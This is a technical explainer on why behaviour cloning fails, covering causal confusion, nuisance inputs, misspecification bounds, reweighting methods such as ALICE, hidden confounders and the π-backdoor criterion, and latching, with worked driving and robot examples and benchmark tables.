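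With the logarithmic loss, the result is starker. Suppose the learner fits a logistic model, which turns the weighted sum into a probability of braking. Flipping both signals at once changes neither the expert's action nor how often the light matches it. The loss has a single minimum, so the weights there must also stay the same under the flip, which is possible only if both signals have a weight of zero. The fitted model brakes with probability 0.99 if the light is on and 0.01 if it is off. It ignores both causes of the expert's action and relies entirely on the nuisance variable. (Without the light, this model would do no better than a coin toss, so in this case the light doesn't make the driving any worse.)

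A richer model fixes the problem completely. If the learner also receives an input that is on when both signals are on, weights of 1 on each signal and −2 on the new input, with a threshold of 0.5, reproduce the expert's rule exactly. Cloning then finds that rule even though the light is still among the inputs.

Knowing the causal graph would also help, even though the fault here is not causal. An engineer who knew the graph would drop the light, which halves the deployed error.

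Even slight misspecification can matter when actions change slowly compared with the frame rate. A learner that minimises held-out error will copy the light whenever copying has a lower error than the best rule it can represent based on the real causes. The error from copying is the rate at which the expert changes action. At ten times the frame rate, the expert in this example would change action on about 0.1% of steps. Copying the light would then have a lower error than a network that predicts the action from its causes with 99.5% accuracy, which is wrong on 0.5% of steps.

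### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues analyse cloning with unlimited data and distinguish three regimes by whether the learner can represent the expert and how far the learner's states can drift from the expert's. They measure this drift by the ratio of the learner's state density to the expert's, and call its maximum $C$.

| Regime | Expert in the candidate set? | Density ratio | What they recommend |
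|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | no condition | collect more data, use a broad set of policies |
| "Goldilocks" | no | at most $C$ | a simulator and the existing demonstrations |
| Hard | no | unbounded | an expert who answers queries during training |

In the easy regime, the learner can drive its error to zero. In the hard regime, it will make mistakes, and some will lead to states with no demonstrations. Spencer and colleagues hold that, in the worst case, the learner then cannot avoid an error of order $T^2\varepsilon$ without further access to the expert. They suspect that many real problems fall into the middle regime, where the expert occasionally visits every state that the learner will reach.

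For that regime they prove

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \min(TCu\varepsilon,\; T^2\varepsilon)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error on the expert's states and $u$, as before, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost. The learner visits any state at most $C$ times as often as the expert does, so it disagrees with the expert on at most a fraction $C\varepsilon$ of its own $T$ steps. Each disagreement adds at most $u$, so together they add at most $TCu\varepsilon$. The second term is the classical bound, which is smaller when $T$ is less than $Cu$.

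The proof doesn't assume misspecification, so the bound also applies to "copy the light" in the basic example. For that rule, $C$ is 50, the ratio given earlier, and $u$ is 1 if cost counts disagreements. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the first term is 100 × 50 × 1 × 0.01 = 50 mistakes and the second is 100.

| Steps $T$ | $TCu\varepsilon$ | $T^2\varepsilon$ | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
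| 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 28.7 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 10,000 | 475.5 |

In the long run, the policy makes exactly fifty mistakes per hundred steps. It makes fewer in the first hundred because it takes a while to drift. The long-run rate equals the bound because both of the wrong rows become 50 times as common, which is the maximum ratio.

The bound is looser for the threshold rule with two signals. $C$ is 100, since the share of each combination with one signal on and the light off rises from 0.0025 to 0.25. The bound therefore allows 75 mistakes in 100 steps, while the rule makes 50 in the long run. The difference comes from the case where both signals and the light are on, which the rule gets wrong but which no longer occurs once the rule is stuck.

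Spencer and colleagues write that the learner's error "concentrates unevenly" on features that create feedback. In the two-signal example, the rule is wrong in 0.75% of cases overall but in 100% of cases where one signal is on and the light is off.

### Reweighting the demonstrations

If the density ratio is finite, the demonstrations contain the right action for every state that the learner reaches, just too rarely. ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), the method that Spencer and colleagues propose, gives those demonstrations more weight. Its simplest version works as follows:

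1. Train a policy by cloning.
2. Run it in a simulator and record the states it visits.
3. For each state $s$ in the demonstrations, estimate the ratio $r(s)$ of how often the learner visits it to how often the expert does.
4. Retrain with each demonstration weighted by its ratio, minimising $\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[\,r(s)\,\ell(\pi(s),a)\,]$.
5. Repeat from step 2, adding each new weighted loss to the earlier ones.

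The repetition is necessary because retraining changes the policy and therefore the states it visits. Unlike DAgger, the procedure requires no new labels from the expert.

In the two-signal example, suppose one round produces a policy stuck off the brake and the next a policy stuck on it. The combined weights make all eight input combinations equally important. Any threshold rule then gets at least one combination wrong with the light off and at least one wrong with the light on. Only rules that ignore the light make just two errors, so the retrained policy ignores it. Its deployed error is 25%, and checking all the threshold rules confirms that none has a lower deployed error.

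ALICE's extra cost is guaranteed to be at most $Tu(\varepsilon + \gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the error in the estimated ratios. This bound lacks the factor $C$ in cloning's bound, but its $\varepsilon$ is the error on the *reweighted* demonstrations. In the example, reweighting raises $\varepsilon$ from 0.75% to 25%. With exact ratios, the bound is therefore 25 mistakes in 100 steps, one third of cloning's 75. It would be less than one if $\varepsilon$ had stayed at 0.75%. The learner still can't represent the expert, and reweighting only moves its mistakes to where they do less harm.

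There is also a slip in the theorem's definition of $\gamma$, which is the average of the estimated ratio minus the true one, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. Under this definition, a weight of 1 for every demonstration counts as a perfect estimate, because the true ratios also average 1 over the expert's states. But using those weights is plain cloning, for which the resulting bound is false. Instead, $\gamma$ should be the average *absolute* error.

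ALICE needs a simulator that accurately shows where the policy would go, which for driving includes how other road users react. The expert must also have visited every state that the learner will reach. The method also requires estimating the ratios, which is difficult for inputs such as camera images. Spencer and colleagues suggest raising the estimates to a power between 0 and 1, which limits extreme weights but brings the method closer to plain cloning.

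They also analyse a variant that compares the states resulting from the learner's and the expert's actions. This variant doesn't require a bounded ratio, but the learner must be able to return to the expert's distribution of states within a single step, which they acknowledge is often a very strong requirement. In their appendix, they describe a problem where recovery takes $k$ steps. On this problem, both cloning and ALICE can reach an error of order $T^2\varepsilon$, while DAgger stays at order $kT\varepsilon$.

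Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a problem that reweighting can't solve. A limited learner may do best by going somewhere the expert never goes. For example, someone with poor balance should walk around a tightrope course, but demonstrations of walking on the tightrope contain no labels for that route. Their own method also trains the policy from states that a limited learner is more likely to be able to reach, taken from other data such as imperfect robot demonstrations.

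Tagor and colleagues observe that methods in this family change where the training loss is evaluated but not its target, the observational conditional. This doesn't count against the methods in the two-signal example, because that target is already correct.

### Misspecification without feedback

*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case without feedback, which tests whether feedback is the only reason a restricted learner fails. A model receives a context and then produces a sequence of $H$ binary symbols. Its predictions don't depend on the symbols it has already produced, so early mistakes can't affect later predictions.

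Take $H = 100$. In 99% of cases the context is common and the right output is 100 fair coin flips. In the other 1% the right output is 100 ones. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1. It produces a one with probability $\sigma(\theta/10)$ in the common context and $\sigma(\theta)$ in the rare one, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$.

| | $\theta = 0$ | $\theta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
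| Chance of a one, common context | 50% (correct) | 52.5% |
| Chance of a one, rare context | 50% | 73% |
| Avoidable log loss per sequence | 0.693 | 0.437 |

The maximum likelihood estimate is $\theta = 1$. This shifts the number of ones in the common context by half a standard deviation, so 99% of outputs come from a noticeably wrong distribution. It barely improves the outputs in the rare context, where the chance of producing 100 ones in a row is still only about 1 in 40 trillion. The logarithmic loss adds up over the sequence, so a rare context that the model predicts badly at every step can outweigh a common one that it predicts perfectly.

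Jiang and colleagues measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between whole sequences, which can't exceed a fixed maximum. The maximum-likelihood model's error is larger than the best available model's by a factor proportional to $H$, even with infinite data and exact optimisation. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* proves that such a factor can arise with every method that sums a separate loss for each step, including the objectives used when an expert answers queries. Comparing whole sequences avoids the factor but is computationally impractical. For one class of models, Jiang and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that reduces the factor to $\sqrt{H}$ or less.

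*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) finds that the factor of $H$ disappears if one measures error by the KL divergence between whole sequences. In the example, the rare context gives every value of $\theta$ a substantial KL divergence from the truth, so by that measure there is no good model that cloning could fail to find. But a bounded measure seems more relevant for judging what a policy does on a typical run.

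This example contains no nuisance variable and no confounding, so misspecification can do damage without a causal mistake. The example doesn't show that misspecification explains the published failures. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* cites de Haan and colleagues and Spencer and colleagues as evidence that it may, although de Haan and colleagues attribute the failures they report to the learner choosing the wrong causes.

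### What the benchmarks show

Spencer and colleagues tested plain cloning on standard control tasks, using 25 trajectories per task from experts trained by reinforcement learning, and averaged the results over seven random seeds. Their appendix also reports results for most of these tasks with the previous action added to the learner's inputs, a setup similar to the 2019 tests. The table combines the two sets of results. Higher scores are better, so a negative score is better the closer it is to zero.

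| Task | Expert | Cloning | Cloning, previous action added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 ± 11.5 | −78.4 ± 14.2 | −80.0 ± 18.0 |
| MountainCar | −99.6 ± 10.9 | −107.8 ± 16.4 | −105.4 ± 16.6 |
| Reacher | −4.4 ± 1.3 | −4.9 ± 2.4 | −4.5 ± 1.4 |
| Hopper | 3,554 ± 216 | 3,258 ± 396 | not reported |
| Walker2d | 5,496 ± 89 | 5,349 ± 634 | 4,451 ± 1,491 |
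| HalfCheetah | 4,515 ± 111 | 4,388 ± 495 | 4,338 ± 792 |
| Ant | 4,186 ± 1,081 | 3,353 ± 1,801 | 2,919 ± 1,968 |

(The HalfCheetah figures are from the appendix. The main text gives 4,487 for the expert and 4,605 for cloning.)

Cloning does well on most of these tasks, with Ant the weakest at 80% of the expert's score. Spencer and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks are too easy to show compounding errors and belong in the realizable regime, with $\varepsilon = 0$. The scores are consistent with this but don't establish it, because a policy can earn a similar reward while often choosing different actions. Spencer and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks report how often the policy disagrees with the expert in the states the policy visits, but they don't report this for their own experiments. They give no scores for ALICE because cloning left little room for improvement.

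MountainCar is the only task in the last column that de Haan and colleagues had also tested with the previous action added. They found that adding it hurt the policy, but here it made no visible difference. MountainCar deducts one point per step, so 25 trajectories contain about 2,500 samples, well above the default of 300 in their released code. This is decent evidence that the MountainCar failure was not inherent in the inputs.

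The table provides no evidence about the harder cases. It has no Hopper result with the previous action and no Atari games, where de Haan and colleagues reported some of their largest drops. On Walker2d, the score was 17% lower with the previous action, and the spread was more than twice as large. If the ± figures are standard deviations across the seven seeds, this drop is only about 1.5 standard errors. Seven seeds are too few to tell whether it is noise or the effect that de Haan and colleagues describe.

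Spencer and colleagues also write that they got reasonable results when they repeated, "with stronger optimization and different model classes", earlier experiments in which cloning had done badly, including those of de Haan and colleagues. They take this as support for model misspecification. But they don't report what happened when they changed only the optimiser or only the model. If longer training alone fixed a task, the original network could represent the expert, and the fault was what Espinosa-Dice and colleagues call optimisation error.

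The controls in the 2019 experiments also count against misspecification as the main cause. When noise replaced the previous action, networks of the same architecture learned to ignore the noise and did well, so they can represent the expert at least approximately. They could have ignored the previous action in the same way. There may still be a small approximation error that the previous action helps to reduce on the recordings. One could test this by enlarging the network, keeping the demonstrations and training procedure fixed, and checking whether the gap between the two policies closes.

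## Hidden causes of the expert's action

More demonstrations and a larger network stop helping when the expert acts on something the learner never sees. De Haan et al. and Spencer et al. agree that such a hidden cause can make cloning fail even with unlimited data.

### A tail light that the drone can't see

Suppose engineers want to learn how people drive from drone footage of a motorway. The footage contains the position and speed of every car, but drivers also react to the tail light of the car in front, which the drone can't see. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a small model in which every variable is 0 or 1. $Z$ is the recorded traffic, $L$ the tail light, $A$ the driver's action and $Y$ the outcome, with 1 for a good one:

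$$L = Z \oplus U, \qquad A = Z \oplus \lnot L, \qquad Y = A \oplus Z \oplus L$$

The symbol $\oplus$ (exclusive or) gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise, and $\lnot$ swaps 0 and 1. The variables $Z$ and $U$ are independent fair coin flips, so their four possible combinations of values are equally likely.

| Traffic $Z$ | Light $L$ | Driver's action $A$ | Outcome $Y$ | Outcome of the other action |
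|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The expert driver always gets the good outcome and so earns 1. In either kind of traffic, the light is on half the time and the driver's action depends on it, so $P(a \mid z)$ is 0.5 for both actions. A clone that matches these probabilities perfectly chooses between the actions at random with equal probability and earns 0.5. No other policy based on $Z$ alone does better, because each action is right half the time in either kind of traffic.

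The clone fits the data perfectly, so more recordings or a larger network can't improve it. Every combination of traffic and action occurs, and there is no feedback because there is only one decision. The recordings would look the same if the driver ignored the light and acted at random, and the clone would then imitate the driver perfectly.

Unlike "copy the light", this clone also does badly on held-out recordings, disagreeing with the driver half the time. An engineer would notice this, but couldn't tell from the recordings whether the driver was erratic or an input was missing.

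It matters which two variables the hidden cause connects. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $A = \lnot U$, so setting the traffic from outside doesn't change how often the driver takes each action. $P(a \mid do(z))$ and $P(a \mid z)$ are therefore both 0.5, and by the test that Spencer and colleagues apply to input and action, the example contains no confounding. The light instead confounds the *action* and the *outcome*. A policy can thus have the right interventional conditional, which de Haan and colleagues describe as sufficient for robustness, and still fail. (They assume that the learner sees everything the expert sees.)

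### When the learner can do without the missing input

A hidden cause of the action does no harm if it has no other route to the outcome. Zhang and colleagues make this exact with the π-backdoor criterion. The ordinary back-door rule concerned paths between an input and the action, whereas this one concerns paths between the action and the outcome. A set of variables $Z$ satisfies it if:

- the policy may use every variable in $Z$ as an input, and
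- $A$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$ in the diagram $G_{\underline{A}}$, which is the causal diagram without the arrows that leave $A$.

In symbols, the second condition is $(Y \perp A \mid Z)$ in $G_{\underline{A}}$. Deleting the arrows out of $A$ removes the action's effect on the outcome, so any remaining dependence has another source, such as a common cause.

Theorem 2 applies when the action affects the outcome. The learner can then match the expert's distribution of outcomes in every model with the given diagram if and only if such a set exists. The imitating policy is $\pi(a \mid z) = P(a \mid z)$, which is cloning on the inputs in $Z$ alone. A short calculation explains why it works:

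$$P(y \mid do(\pi)) = \sum_{z,a} P(z)\,P(a \mid z)\,P(y \mid do(a), z) = \sum_{z,a} P(z)\,P(a \mid z)\,P(y \mid a, z) = P(y)$$

The middle step uses the criterion. When $Z$ is held fixed, the association between action and outcome is entirely causal, so observing the action gives the same prediction as setting it.

The motorway gives one diagram of each kind.

| What the hidden light affects | Path left open with $Z$ fixed | Imitable? |
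|---|---|---|
| Action and outcome | $A \leftarrow L \rightarrow Y$ | no |
| Action only | none | yes, by cloning $P(a \mid z)$ |

In the second diagram, the clone only has to take each action as often as the driver does in the same traffic. It can do this without information about why the driver chose an action on a particular occasion.

Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023) prove in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* that if any set of inputs works, so does the set of all available inputs that directly or indirectly cause the action or the outcome. We therefore only need to check that set.

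"Not imitable" means that no method works for *every* model with that diagram, though imitation may still be possible in a particular model. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a hidden variable affects both action and outcome, yet always choosing action 0 produces a good outcome 82% of the time, the same as the expert. Cloning the expert's action frequencies produces a good outcome only about 70% of the time. To find the better policy, the learner needs extra data, such as a record of what happens between the action and the outcome.

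In 2021, Daniel Kumor, Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim extended the criterion to sequences of actions, where each action $A_t$ gets its own set $Z_t$ of earlier observations. In Tagor and colleagues' version, at every step either $A_t$ must have no influence on the final outcome, or $Z_t$ must block every non-causal path between $A_t$ and that outcome. The check for each action assumes that all later actions follow the learner's policy, since the learner will choose them.

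The sequential check becomes slow on long tasks. Tagor and colleagues needed about four hours to compute the sets for a task with 2,000 steps. Using only a short window of recent steps reduces the computation to seconds, and they prove that this suffices if no influence, hidden or visible, reaches back further than the window.

### An extra input that makes things worse

When there are hidden causes, giving the learner more inputs can do harm that more data won't fix. Zhang and colleagues tested this in an environment based on highD, a collection of drone recordings of motorway traffic. They gave the learner an extra input, whether the car on the left was braking. That car reacts to the same tail light as the driver, and also to the weather, which affects the outcome but isn't in the data. The tail light has no direct effect on the outcome in this environment.

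With the traffic held fixed, the only route from action to outcome besides the real effect is

$$A \leftarrow L \rightarrow W \leftarrow \text{weather} \rightarrow Y$$

where $W$ is the left-hand car's braking. Two arrows meet head to head at $W$, so the path is blocked as long as the policy ignores $W$. Using $W$ as an input opens it. Cloning on the traffic alone reproduced the expert's distribution of outcomes almost exactly, with a distance of 0.0018 (0 means identical). Cloning on both inputs gave a distance of 0.2937.

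Here too, the policy gets worse with an extra input, as de Haan and colleagues describe, but the cause is different. A perfect fit to $P(a \mid x)$ ignores the dashboard light in the braking example, whereas here it uses the left-hand car, because that car does carry information about the driver's action.

### Why reweighting can't help

Spencer and colleagues write that a hidden confounder would appear as covariate shift, and they propose to measure the shift and adjust for it. The tail-light example has no shift to measure, because the traffic comes before the only decision and so has the same distribution whoever drives. Every weight in ALICE, their reweighting method, would be 1, so ALICE would reduce to plain behaviour cloning.

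The earlier example by Tagor and colleagues, in which a robot chooses between an exposed and a sheltered route, adds a shift and shows that reweighting still fails. Leaving out the side on which the goal lies, which makes no difference to the odds, the variables are:

- Wind $U$: nobody observes it, and it blows with probability 1/4 in training.
- Orientation $O$: it is 1 with probability 2/3, and only the expert sees it.
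- Compass $W = O \oplus U$: the learner sees it, and it gives the wrong orientation when the wind blows.
- Expert's route: exposed if $O = 0$ and sheltered if $O = 1$.

When the probability of wind rises to 3/4, the expert's rule stays the same, but the relation between compass and route reverses.

| Compass reading | Expert takes exposed route, training | Expert takes exposed route, windier conditions |
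|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 14% |
| 1 | 14% | 60% |

This is more than covariate shift, because the expert responds differently to each reading. Compass reading 0 also becomes 1.4 times as common. One could correct for that by giving demonstrations with that reading more weight, but 60% of them would still show the expert taking the exposed route.

The same point follows from the loss. Let $d(w)$ be the weight on reading $w$, and $C(\pi(w), w)$ the average loss on that reading if the policy picks route $\pi(w)$. The total is

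$$\sum_w d(w)\, C(\pi(w), w)$$

A policy that can choose freely for each reading minimises each term of the loss separately. Multiplying a term by a positive weight doesn't move its minimum, so reweighting the terms doesn't change which policy is best. Tagor and colleagues prove that this holds for a family of methods, including ones that optimise for the worst case over many possible weightings.

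Reweighting worked for the two signals and the light because the threshold rule couldn't get every case right, and the weights determined which mistakes it made. A learner that can already fit every input doesn't have to trade some mistakes for others.

Leaving out the compass does help. The table gives success rates for policies that either reproduce the expert's probabilities or always take the expert's most likely route.

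| Policy | Training wind | Windier conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Clone with compass, same probabilities | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Clone with compass, most likely route | 68.8% | 39.6% |
| Clone without compass, same probabilities | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Clone without compass, most likely route | 75.0% | 75.0% |

The last policy beats the expert in strong wind only because it always takes the sheltered route, which the wind doesn't affect.

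A policy that takes the most likely route disagrees with the expert on 25% of demonstrations if it uses the compass and 33% if it doesn't. An engineer who chose between the two by held-out error would therefore wrongly keep the compass, however large the dataset. The reason to drop it comes from knowing that the wind affects both the compass and the chance of success.

### A compass in a maze

Tagor and colleagues also ran longer experiments with simulated robots. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot walks through a maze in a wind that neither the expert nor the learner observes. The learner also can't observe which way its body faces, and instead has a compass that is affected by the wind. In HumanoidMaze, hidden earth tremors replace the wind, and the misleading input is a vibration sensor. The distribution of the wind or tremors changes between training and testing.

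The experiments compared four imitation methods with and without causal adjustment, which in these tasks means leaving out the misleading sensor. The table gives success rates for plain cloning and for Causal BC, the adjusted version. The last column gives the best result from two adjusted methods, SQIL and IQ-Learn, which also let the learner practise in the environment.

| Task | Typical length of successful expert run | Expert | Plain cloning | Causal BC | Best of causal SQIL and IQ-Learn |
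|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, medium | 301 steps | 87.6% | 0% | 77.9% | 90.7% |
| AntMaze, large | 648 steps | 55.9% | 0% | 39.8% | 58.9% |
| HumanoidMaze, medium | 976 steps | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 24.7% |
| HumanoidMaze, large | 1,463 steps | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

All four unadjusted methods scored 0% in both ant mazes and at most 5.4% in the humanoid ones. The adjusted and unadjusted versions used the same network settings, so the choice of inputs matters a lot in the ant mazes. The largest maze provides little evidence either way, because even the expert rarely finished it and most of the learners had only 100 attempts.

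Even with the right inputs, errors still compounded. Causal BC reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in the medium ant maze, 71.2% in the large one and 30.8% in the medium humanoid maze. In the large ant maze, it followed the expert's path at first, then drifted to places missing from the demonstrations and couldn't recover. The humanoid is also a harder robot to control, with 21 controls instead of the ant's 8, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of length.

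SQIL applies reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the expert's recorded steps and 0 for the learner's own. SQIL and IQ-Learn held up better on the longer tasks, presumably because acting in the environment during training let the learner learn to recover from its own mistakes. Such training was not enough by itself, since causal GAIL also used it and fell from 74.1% in the medium ant maze to 7.3% in the large one.

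Test runs in the training conditions did not reveal the problem. When the wind had the same distribution as in the demonstrations, GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn earned similar returns with and without the compass. "Copy the light" is much easier to detect, because it gets stuck on its first test drive.

Tagor and colleagues then varied how far the wind deflected the compass in the medium ant maze.

| Deflection | Plain cloning | Causal BC | SQIL with compass | Causal SQIL |
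|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 47.7% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 86.5% |
| 50% | 30.6% | 81.1% | 0% | 87.8% |
| 85% | 0% | 81.6% | 0% | 82.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.9% | 0% | 90.7% |

When both used a slightly unreliable compass, plain cloning did much worse than SQIL. Tagor and colleagues attribute this to the two faults together, because the compass pushes the robot slightly off course and a policy trained without practice can't get back. Dropping a sensor can also reduce performance. At 15% deflection, GAIL succeeded 80.5% of the time with the compass and 76.6% without it.

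### The diagram has to come from somewhere

Causal adjustment requires knowing the causal diagram in advance. Tagor and colleagues could easily supply it because they had built the environments. In a real system, it must come from an engineer's knowledge or a separate attempt to infer it. They warn that an error in the diagram, such as a missing arrow from a hidden cause to the action, can lead to choosing the wrong inputs and learning a biased policy. Neither held-out error nor a test run in the training conditions would reliably expose the mistake.

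Knowing which causal links depend on context can sometimes show that imitation is possible when it seems impossible. Jamshidi and colleagues consider a driver who follows a speed limit that is missing from the data. In heavy traffic the limit doesn't affect the driver's speed, so the learner can imitate the driver there, though not on an open road. If a hidden variable affects the action only in some contexts and the outcome only in others, it may not prevent imitation in any of them. Under a further assumption about the diagram, checking each context separately is enough to establish that imitation is possible. In general, however, deciding whether imitation is possible is NP-hard when arrows can depend on context, whereas the original criterion needs only one quick check.

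### Noisy measurements of a hidden cause

Often the learner has only an imperfect measurement of what the expert saw. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) studies an expert who acts on the current state $S_t$ and on a hidden variable from the previous step, $U_{t-1}$. The learner sees the state and a noisy measurement $W_{t-1}$ of the hidden variable. For example, a new hospital may calibrate its devices differently, which changes what the measurement implies about the patient, even if clinicians there follow the same rule.

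They propose to imitate $P(a \mid do(s))$ instead of $P(a \mid s)$ or $P(a \mid s, w)$. For a deterministic expert $\pi_E$,

$$P(a \mid do(s)) = \sum_u \mathbb{1}[\pi_E(s,u) = a]\; P(U_{t-1} = u)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This target depends on how common each hidden value is in the whole population. It doesn't depend on how the hidden variable correlates with the current state or how the device measures it. If the hidden variable is independent of the state, the target picks the same actions as cloning on the state alone.

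Suppose, in a simplified clinical case, that 40% of all patients have high blood lactate, a sign of poor circulation, but 70% of patients with low blood pressure do. For patients with low pressure, clinicians step up treatment exactly when lactate is high, but the learner is given only the blood pressure.

| Rule for patients with low pressure | Agreement in the training hospital | Agreement where lactate and pressure are unrelated |
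|---|---|---|
| Clone of $P(a \mid s)$: step up treatment | 70% | 40% |
| Based on $P(a \mid do(s))$: do not | 30% | 60% |

The two targets differ here, and more data would not remove the difference. But the causal target is worse in the training hospital because it discards a correlation that is useful there. It protects against certain changes, so whether to use it depends on how likely those changes are. Bo and Ghassami accept that without a shift, cloning on the measurements is often sensible. Their target also doesn't recover missing information, and it still earns 0.5 in the tail-light example.

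Estimating $P(a \mid do(s))$ without seeing $U_{t-1}$ requires two separate clues to it. Bo and Ghassami use the noisy measurement and the previous state. With the current state fixed, both the expert's action and the measurement vary with the previous state only because the hidden variable does. If all variables have a finite number of values, comparing the two patterns gives a set of linear equations:

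$$P(A \mid do(s)) = P_{A \mid Z,s}\; P_{W \mid Z,s}^{-1}\; P_W$$

Here $Z$ is the previous state, $P_{A \mid Z,s}$ and $P_{W \mid Z,s}$ are tables of conditional probabilities from the recordings, and $P_W$ is the overall distribution of the measurement. The inverse exists only if the clues can distinguish all values of the hidden variable. The method also assumes that the measurement depends on the hidden variable and not directly on the state, so it too requires causal knowledge.

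Bo and Ghassami tested their method on hourly intensive-care records with real vital signs. The records didn't include the clinicians' treatment decisions, so they simulated those with a rule that used lactate. Their method imitated the simulated decisions better than both forms of cloning when the patient population or the measurement noise changed. This is modest evidence, because the simulation included the kind of hidden cause that the method assumes.

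### When nobody knows how the hidden cause was distributed

A learner may be unable to use old demonstrations that omit a variable the expert saw, even if the learner can see that variable after deployment. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies a context that stays fixed during each episode. The expert sees this context, but the recordings omit it. The learner sees it after deployment but doesn't know how often each context occurred in the recorded episodes.

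Suppose an expert recommends film 1 to 70% of users and film 2 to the rest, depending only on whether the user is from country A or country B, which the log omits. If 70% of the logged users came from A, the expert gave film 1 to A and film 2 to B. If 70% came from B, the expert did the reverse. Both possibilities produce the same log, but a learner that assumes the wrong one will recommend the wrong film to every user. Knowing each country's share of the logged users would show which possibility is correct.

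Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that such a pair of experts exists whenever the context does not affect how the state changes and there are at least as many contexts as actions. Each expert's policy is the best possible under its own reward function and the worst possible under the other's. The demonstrations are consistent with both policies, so imitation can be catastrophic.

At the other extreme, the context may affect how the state changes but not the reward. In that case, if every context that occurs in use also occurred in the demonstrations, any deterministic policy that visits states and takes actions as often as the expert did is optimal. When the reward depends on the context, the learner needs more than demonstrations. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that a learner that also observes rewards can still use the demonstrations to reach an optimal policy, even without knowing how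 the contexts were distributed.

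## Histories, hidden context and repeated actions

When one observation doesn't show everything the expert knows, engineers often give the learner a history of past observations. A single camera frame doesn't show how fast a car is moving, for example, but two frames do. But a history also reveals the expert's earlier actions, which are very good predictors of the next one. Policies trained on histories often repeat their previous actions, which researchers call latching. Swamy and colleagues cite driving studies that report latching in steering, braking and acceleration.

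### A sensor that is sometimes wrong

A small change to the braking example produces latching even with unlimited data. The learner now detects the obstacle only through a sensor whose reading is wrong at random on 10% of steps. It also sees the dashboard light, which again shows the previous action. The expert still sees the road perfectly.

Suppose the light is off and the sensor reports an obstacle. While the expert drives, the light being off means that there was no obstacle one step ago, so the chance of one now is only 0.01. A correct report therefore has probability 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, and a false alarm 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099. The expert brakes only if the report is correct:

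$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light off, sensor reports obstacle}) = \frac{0.009}{0.009 + 0.099} = 0.083$$

Now suppose a mechanic has switched the light off. The light then carries no information about the road, and an obstacle is present half the time, so the probability is (0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

| Light | Sensor | Share of demonstrations | P(brake), expert driving normally | P(brake), someone sets the light |
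|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | clear | 0.446 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| off | obstacle | 0.054 | 0.083 | 0.9 |
| on | clear | 0.054 | 0.917 | 0.1 |
| on | obstacle | 0.446 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

In the last column, someone sets the light but the sensor works normally. If someone set the sensor reading as well, the expert would ignore both and brake half the time. De Haan and colleagues give $P(a \mid do(x))$ for the whole input vector as the target for a robust policy, but here it is 0.5 in every row, which is useless for driving. The useful target intervenes on the light, because the policy controls it, and conditions on the sensor reading.

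A clone that always takes the most probable action copies the light in all four rows. In general, if the obstacle switches with probability $s$ and the sensor is wrong with probability $q$, the clone ignores an obstacle report when the light is off if

$$s(1-q) < (1-s)q, \quad \text{that is, if } s < q$$

The clone therefore starts copying the light once the sensor's error rate exceeds the switching rate of 1%. When the sensor is wrong 0.9% of the time, the clone follows it and is wrong on 0.9% of steps on the road. At 1.1%, the clone copies the light and is wrong on about half of them.

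A clone can also sample its actions, braking with the probabilities in the fourth column. Let $e$ be its long-run error on the road. The light shows its last action, so the light disagrees with the present obstacle with probability $m = 0.99e + 0.01(1-e)$. If the light agrees with the obstacle, the clone errs with probability 0.9 × 0.0011 + 0.1 × 0.0833 = 0.0093. If it disagrees, the clone errs with probability 1 − (0.9 × 0.0833 + 0.1 × 0.0011) = 0.925. So

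$$e = 0.0093\,(1-m) + 0.925\,m$$

which gives $e = 0.18$. Once the light is wrong, the clone has only a 7.5% chance per step of correcting itself.

| Rule | Held-out error | Deployed error |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable action (copies the light) | 1% | 50% |
| Sampled action | 1.8% | 18% |
| Follow the sensor, ignore the light | 10% | 10% |
| Follow the sensor if its last two readings agree, otherwise repeat the last action | 1.9% | 3.2% |

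The rule with the lowest held-out error again drives worst. The last rule drives best of the four even though it uses the previous action, so relying on that action isn't always a mistake. It works because two matching readings can override the previous action.

Giving the clone more past sensor readings doesn't help. Two obstacle reports in a row should raise the probability of an obstacle to 0.987 if the light is ignored. But in the demonstrations the light shows exactly whether there was an obstacle one step ago, so earlier readings add no information and the clone's estimate stays at 0.083.

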